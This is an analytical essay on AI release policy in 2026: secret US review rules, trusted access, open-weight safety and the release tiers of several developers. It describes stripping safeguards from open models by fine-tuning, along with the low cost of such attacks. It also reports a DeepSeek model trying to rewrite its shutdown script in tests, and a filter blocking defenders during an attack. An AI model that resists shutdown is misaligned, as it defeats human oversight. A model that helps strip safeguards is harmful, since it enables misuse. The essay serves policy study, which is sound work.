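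Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the records on 1 September. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group sued because the government was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no outside oversight. On 30 October the administration said it would release none of the 30 documents it had found, totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page text of the framework, dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

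Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its exact tests of a model's hacking ability, a developer could tune a model to score just under the threshold, and an attacker could learn which methods worried the agency. De Mooy responds that export controls have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. With a public threshold, a company could know whether it needed to ask for approval without knowing how officials would test its product.

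### When the gatekeeper has aims of its own

Limits on access are meant to stop people with narrow goals, but whoever runs them may have such goals too. Conner gives a hypothetical example. Because the rules are secret, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. One party would then have the best AI for planning its campaign, and voters might never find out. A president could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

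A gatekeeper can also demand favours from the developer. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions on what its models may output. xAI's changes to Grok showed how easily a company can alter a model's political answers, so a developer anxious to launch might readily agree to such changes.

Bad motives are hard to prove because a biased decision can look like a cautious one. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of its models before the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials were punishing the company and did not seriously fear Fable 5. No public evidence settles this, and officials could have sent the same letter whether they were worried about the jailbreak or using it as a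 pretext.

Companies also control who can use AI models. Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who received their strongest hacking models, and often chose large business customers. They had no more duty than the White House to explain whom they had left out, and they could favour customers who spent more.

De Mooy proposes several protections, which would suit a private gatekeeper nearly as well as a public one:

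- Published criteria for covered models and trusted partners would make favouritism easier to spot. She writes that roughly 100 organisations had approved access in August, under no published rules.
- A fixed time limit, with release as the default when it runs out, would stop officials from helping a competitor simply by being slow.
- Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority would give a company something to challenge.
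- Annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result would let outsiders notice a pattern.

Conner would also let courts review a restriction and Congress overturn it. A bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also require independent audits of frontier systems. Outside auditors are particularly useful where secrecy is justified, because they can read a classified test or a company's customer list without publishing it.

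If a company wins its appeal after three months, open-weight models may already have made up most of its lead, so the time limit probably matters more than the appeal. None of these critics would abolish the power to stop a release. Conner thinks presidents may need a temporary version of it, and Anthropic wrote on the day it lost its models that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law.

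### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, without a government order. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Customers keep the models they already have.

Anthropic had called its safeguards the strongest it had ever used, so the pause is a significant admission. A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one, because each jailbreak unlocks more. Anthropic also gives up public sales of a new model while it waits, which makes its decision more credible than a warning about another company's product.

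The pause's effect on misuse depends on what other developers do. OpenAI was still selling its own frontier models, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro already matched Mythos 5 at hacking, so the pause protects people only from abilities that only Anthropic's unreleased models have. It also widens the gap between the company and its customers. After 14 days, Anthropic's researchers may use each new frontier model for their own work on making AI more capable, but the public has no date for access. People who fear misuse most will think the protection is worth the wider gap, while those more worried about concentration of power will want an outsider to judge when the filters are ready.

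### A hospital with two security staff

A small rural hospital might have two people looking after its computers, with old equipment and little money, yet it faces the same attackers as everyone else. Those two could use a filtered model on general release, like Fable 5, or apply for trusted access to a less filtered one, like Mythos 5.

| | General release | Trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| When they can start | On launch day | After an application and checks, if they are accepted |
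| What the model will do | Routine repairs and advice, but it may refuse work that resembles an attack | Most defensive work, including testing whether a flaw is exploitable |
| Who else has it | Everyone, including attackers, who face the same filters | Other approved organisations |
| What could go wrong | A filter blocks them during a break-in, as closed models reportedly did to Hugging Face | They never get on the list, or an order like that of 12 June removes them from it |

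Trusted access would be better for the hospital, but it probably can't get it. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so a list of 100 organisations would leave out nearly all of them. Under Trump's order, officials should help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But someone would still have to vet thousands of applicants, and a hospital with two security staff has nobody to spare for the paperwork.

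The unfiltered model might not help these two people much more than the filtered one. Suppose the filtered model finds 50 flaws in the hospital's systems and the unfiltered one finds 200, but the staff can repair only five a week. For the first ten weeks they would fix the same number with either model, though the unfiltered one might help them choose which to fix first. If trusted access took three months, they would do better to start with the filtered model on launch day than to wait.

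Trusted access is more useful to a company that makes the software hospitals use. The company has engineers to fix the flaws the model finds, and each fix can protect every hospital that installs it. Access therefore does the most good when it goes to software makers and to security firms that serve many small clients. The clearinghouse in Trump's order, which is meant to find flaws and distribute fixes, could work in the same way. The hospital would then benefit from the strongest model without having access to it, as long as its two staff had time to install the updates.

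## Whether open models can be released safely

A hospital that can't get trusted access to a closed model could download an open-weight one instead. It would not have to apply, and no government order could take the model away during a break-in. But the hospital's attackers could download the same model, and nobody could take it away from them either.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights can't see what people do with them, can't recall them, and can't stop users from removing the safeguards. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but once one person has done it and shared the model, people without that skill can download it. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that he had found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had retrained to have no safeguards (Casper, 2025).

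*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences do not reliably prevent misuse either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

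A developer could keep partial control by publishing most of a model's layers (the successive stages of its calculations) and running the rest on its own servers. Casper thinks researchers still have to work out how to make this secure and efficient. This approach would also remove much of the point of open weights, because nobody could use the whole model if the developer switched its part off.

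### Building safety into the weights

When a model's weights are published, filters stay on the developer's servers, so any safeguard that remains has to be in the weights themselves. Researchers call such a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives attempts to train it away. They often measure this by the number of training steps it withstands. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples.

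One approach adds protection after the main training, for example by making a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous subject. Researchers who propose such methods often report that the protection withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that outside testers have found the best methods withstand only several hundred, and its own tests defeated most current defences of this kind. Casper gives a lower figure, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

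Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text about biological hazards before training. Casper says this made models about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods did. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

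Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can work for whole scientific fields, but not for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody knows whether it could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering offers little protection against fraud or propaganda, because no filter could remove everything that teaches a model to write a persuasive letter. An attacker might also let the model search the web for the knowledge that was filtered out.

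*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) questions whether filtering makes models tamper-resistant at all. Two models can give the same answers while storing the same knowledge in differently arranged numbers, and one arrangement can be harder to change by further training. The researchers rearranged an unfiltered model in this way and, with few resources, reproduced the resistance that earlier work had credited to filtering. If they are right, the tenfold improvement is weak evidence that an attacker would struggle to teach a filtered model what it lacks. Filtering could still stop a casual user from getting dangerous answers from an unaltered model.

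Even the larger figures would mean only a short delay for an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a better defence raised the cost from a hypothetical $30 to $3,000, it would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang, which could then share the altered model with the teenager.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

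Users can alter an open-weight model, so its developer learns little about the worst case by testing only the published version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

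The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They did not publish either version.

The biology tests compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the best of the open models, but it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

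The training for hacking barely helped. The altered model scored below o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological risk from open models but did not greatly advance what such models could do. This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss.

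The comparison with other open models was cautious because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training. The comparison with o3 was less cautious because it used a version without refusals, which assumes that attackers can get everything they want from o3 despite its safeguards. If the safeguards stop most people, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests. For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure how much it added to what other open models could do.

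The test result also applies only to August 2025. Attackers can apply later tools and training methods to the same weights, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if a new test shows greater risk. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

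Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI for following its own rules without outside oversight. But OpenAI had reported testing its open-weight model before release by retraining it for harm. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without a comparable evaluation. A year later, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

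### How the baseline rises

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that people could already use, and each new release raises that baseline. Suppose a company will publish a model only if it scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model on a hacking test. The best open model scores 40 and the company's new model scores 55, so the company keeps its weights private. A rival then publishes a model that scores 54. The company can now publish its model, which scores only one point higher, although the model is as capable as before.

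GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards could also fall suddenly if one company lowers its own and many others follow at once.

Developers could make a gradual rise in risk easier to notice by reporting two baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts what people could do without modern AI (for instance, using the technology of 2023) with what they can do using the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A company needs the first to judge how much all releases together have increased the danger, and the second to judge what its own release would change.

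### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Within a day of its launch, it took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 in a widely watched web-programming ranking, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 during the 11 days before the weights came out. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

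| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress in The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Tasks in which the model used a browser flaw to run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking and reached step 11 on average. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the evaluators gave the models initial access to it.

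Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the network or trying to write code that exploits software flaws. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model.

UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also had no power to delay the release of the weights, and Moonshot had already announced when it would publish them. Offering a model as a service before releasing its weights can reveal problems, but it prevents harm only if the developer is willing to change its plans.

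Moonshot's licence does little to prevent misuse. As TechInformed explains, anyone may use, modify and share the model, but some businesses that sell access to it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. These terms mainly protect the company's revenue. The cost of running the model is a bigger obstacle to misuse. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. An attacker could rent access instead, but the company hosting the model might then notice the misuse.

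By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly linked a major attack to Kimi K3. This is only weak evidence that the release was safe, because a developer has no user account to inspect when someone runs a private copy. Kimi K3's release now adds little to what attackers can do, mainly because they have had the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro since November.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for releasing models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) lists the four risks the summary covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of control over AI systems. None of the four includes lawful misuse, such as flooding a tribunal with weak appeals. DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately, so a decision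 to offer a model online does not allow staff to publish its weights.

DeepSeek's policy requires every candidate for open release to be tested without the filters that protect the hosted service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them. Removing the filters is still a milder test than OpenAI's, which also retrained the model for harmful uses.

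DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish its weights after the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare its risks with "red lines" that no model should cross, take steps to reduce those risks, consider releasing it in phases, and get approval from its ethics committee.
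- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the committee approves and a written assessment shows that the remaining risk is far enough below the red lines.

The table applies these tiers to a hypothetical model. The scores are invented, and DeepSeek's staff would use their judgement instead of fixed numbers.

| Risk | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
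|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 68 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 55 | 35 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 72 | 73 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 50 | 25 | L1 |

The new model reaches the frontier only in manipulation, but the strictest condition still applies because publishing the weights would release all its abilities together. DeepSeek could approve a filtered version for its website and keep the weights private. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the unfiltered model stays well below the red line for manipulation.

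Suppose DeepSeek waits three months. In that time, a rival publishes a model that scores 70 for cyberattacks and 75 for manipulation, and the best closed models improve further. DeepSeek's model hasn't changed, but it is now in L1 for all four risks, so DeepSeek can publish it without the red-line analysis. The red lines don't rise when competitors release better models, but DeepSeek checks a model against them only if it at least matches the best open one, so the policy still allows the baseline to rise.

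DeepSeek checks its own compliance. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company's ethics committee will have at least seven members from management and the security, legal, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep its safety evaluators independent of the staff who manage releases.

DeepSeek will release each new model with a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing, but it has not promised to release its full analysis of the safety margin. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), the Chinese reporter Liu Xiaojie questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders can test the weights only after DeepSeek publishes them, when it is too late to prevent the release.

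### What governments allow

A law could require testing by someone other than the developer. The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties, unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code published in July 2025 to help developers comply recommends the same core safety measures for open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, and to warn the businesses that build on their models, because open models are so difficult to monitor afterwards. European rules have less effect on developers elsewhere, but people in Europe can still download those developers' weights.

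In the United States, much of the debate is about Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed its concerns in *Red Lines* (2026), published in June. In August, it argued for restrictions in a Just Security article (CNAS, 2026), citing tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS also objects that Chinese developers use smuggled chips and that China's armed forces use the models.

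Weak refusals are a poor reason to ban only Chinese models, since people can remove them from American open-weight models too. Criminals would also ignore a ban, as Amodei argued when he rejected the idea. A ban might protect an American bank from hidden faults in a Chinese model, but that is a different aim. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed models and let other countries lead in open ones. The administration's secret review framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models, so combining it with a ban would make these the least restricted models.

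Export controls have limits too. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, since a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. In January 2025, the Biden administration also wrote a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed weights, but exempted published ones. The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule that May, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

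China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, but Webster argues that it has not decided how to balance openness with control. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and also to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might cause a crackdown. He doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the government already monitors the online platforms that dissidents would need to reach many people.

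In early July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to consider curbing foreign access to their best models, and one option was to bar public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS. On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

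The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also cover tools that generate malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). As that title suggests, Z.ai was publishing a new open-weight model while the government consulted on the rules.

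The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a developer's online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This is almost the reverse of the American order of 12 June, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's hosted models. Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could keep using a model on a Chinese company's servers, where the company can monitor them and cut them off.

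| Rule or proposal | Effect on open weights | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and voluntary code | Safety measures before release for the most capable models | People can download weights published elsewhere |
| US proposals to ban Chinese models | American businesses would have to use other models | Criminals would ignore the ban, and American open models would remain |
| US export controls | Fewer chips for foreign developers | No effect on weights already published |
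| China's draft export controls | Might keep some of the strongest Chinese models from foreign users | Still a draft in late October, with no effect on existing copies |

### Countries that build on open models

China's draft proposal matters most to countries that don't train their own models from scratch. In October, CNAS published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The paper considers the consequences for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to develop and run AI under its own control.

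Many governments currently depend on open weights to build their own language models. A CNAS index lists 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, including 50 to build language models. Forty of those 50 disclose their methods, and 23 of the 40 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's co-authors. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe could replace its dependence on American closed models with dependence on Chinese open ones.

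Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which protects these governments from losing access to it. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in one evening, whereas neither Beijing nor Washington could remove a model that a ministry had already downloaded. But the ministry would have no right to the next version. If China stopped publishing its best models, the ministry could keep using its old one, but attackers with newer models could find software flaws that the old one could not detect.
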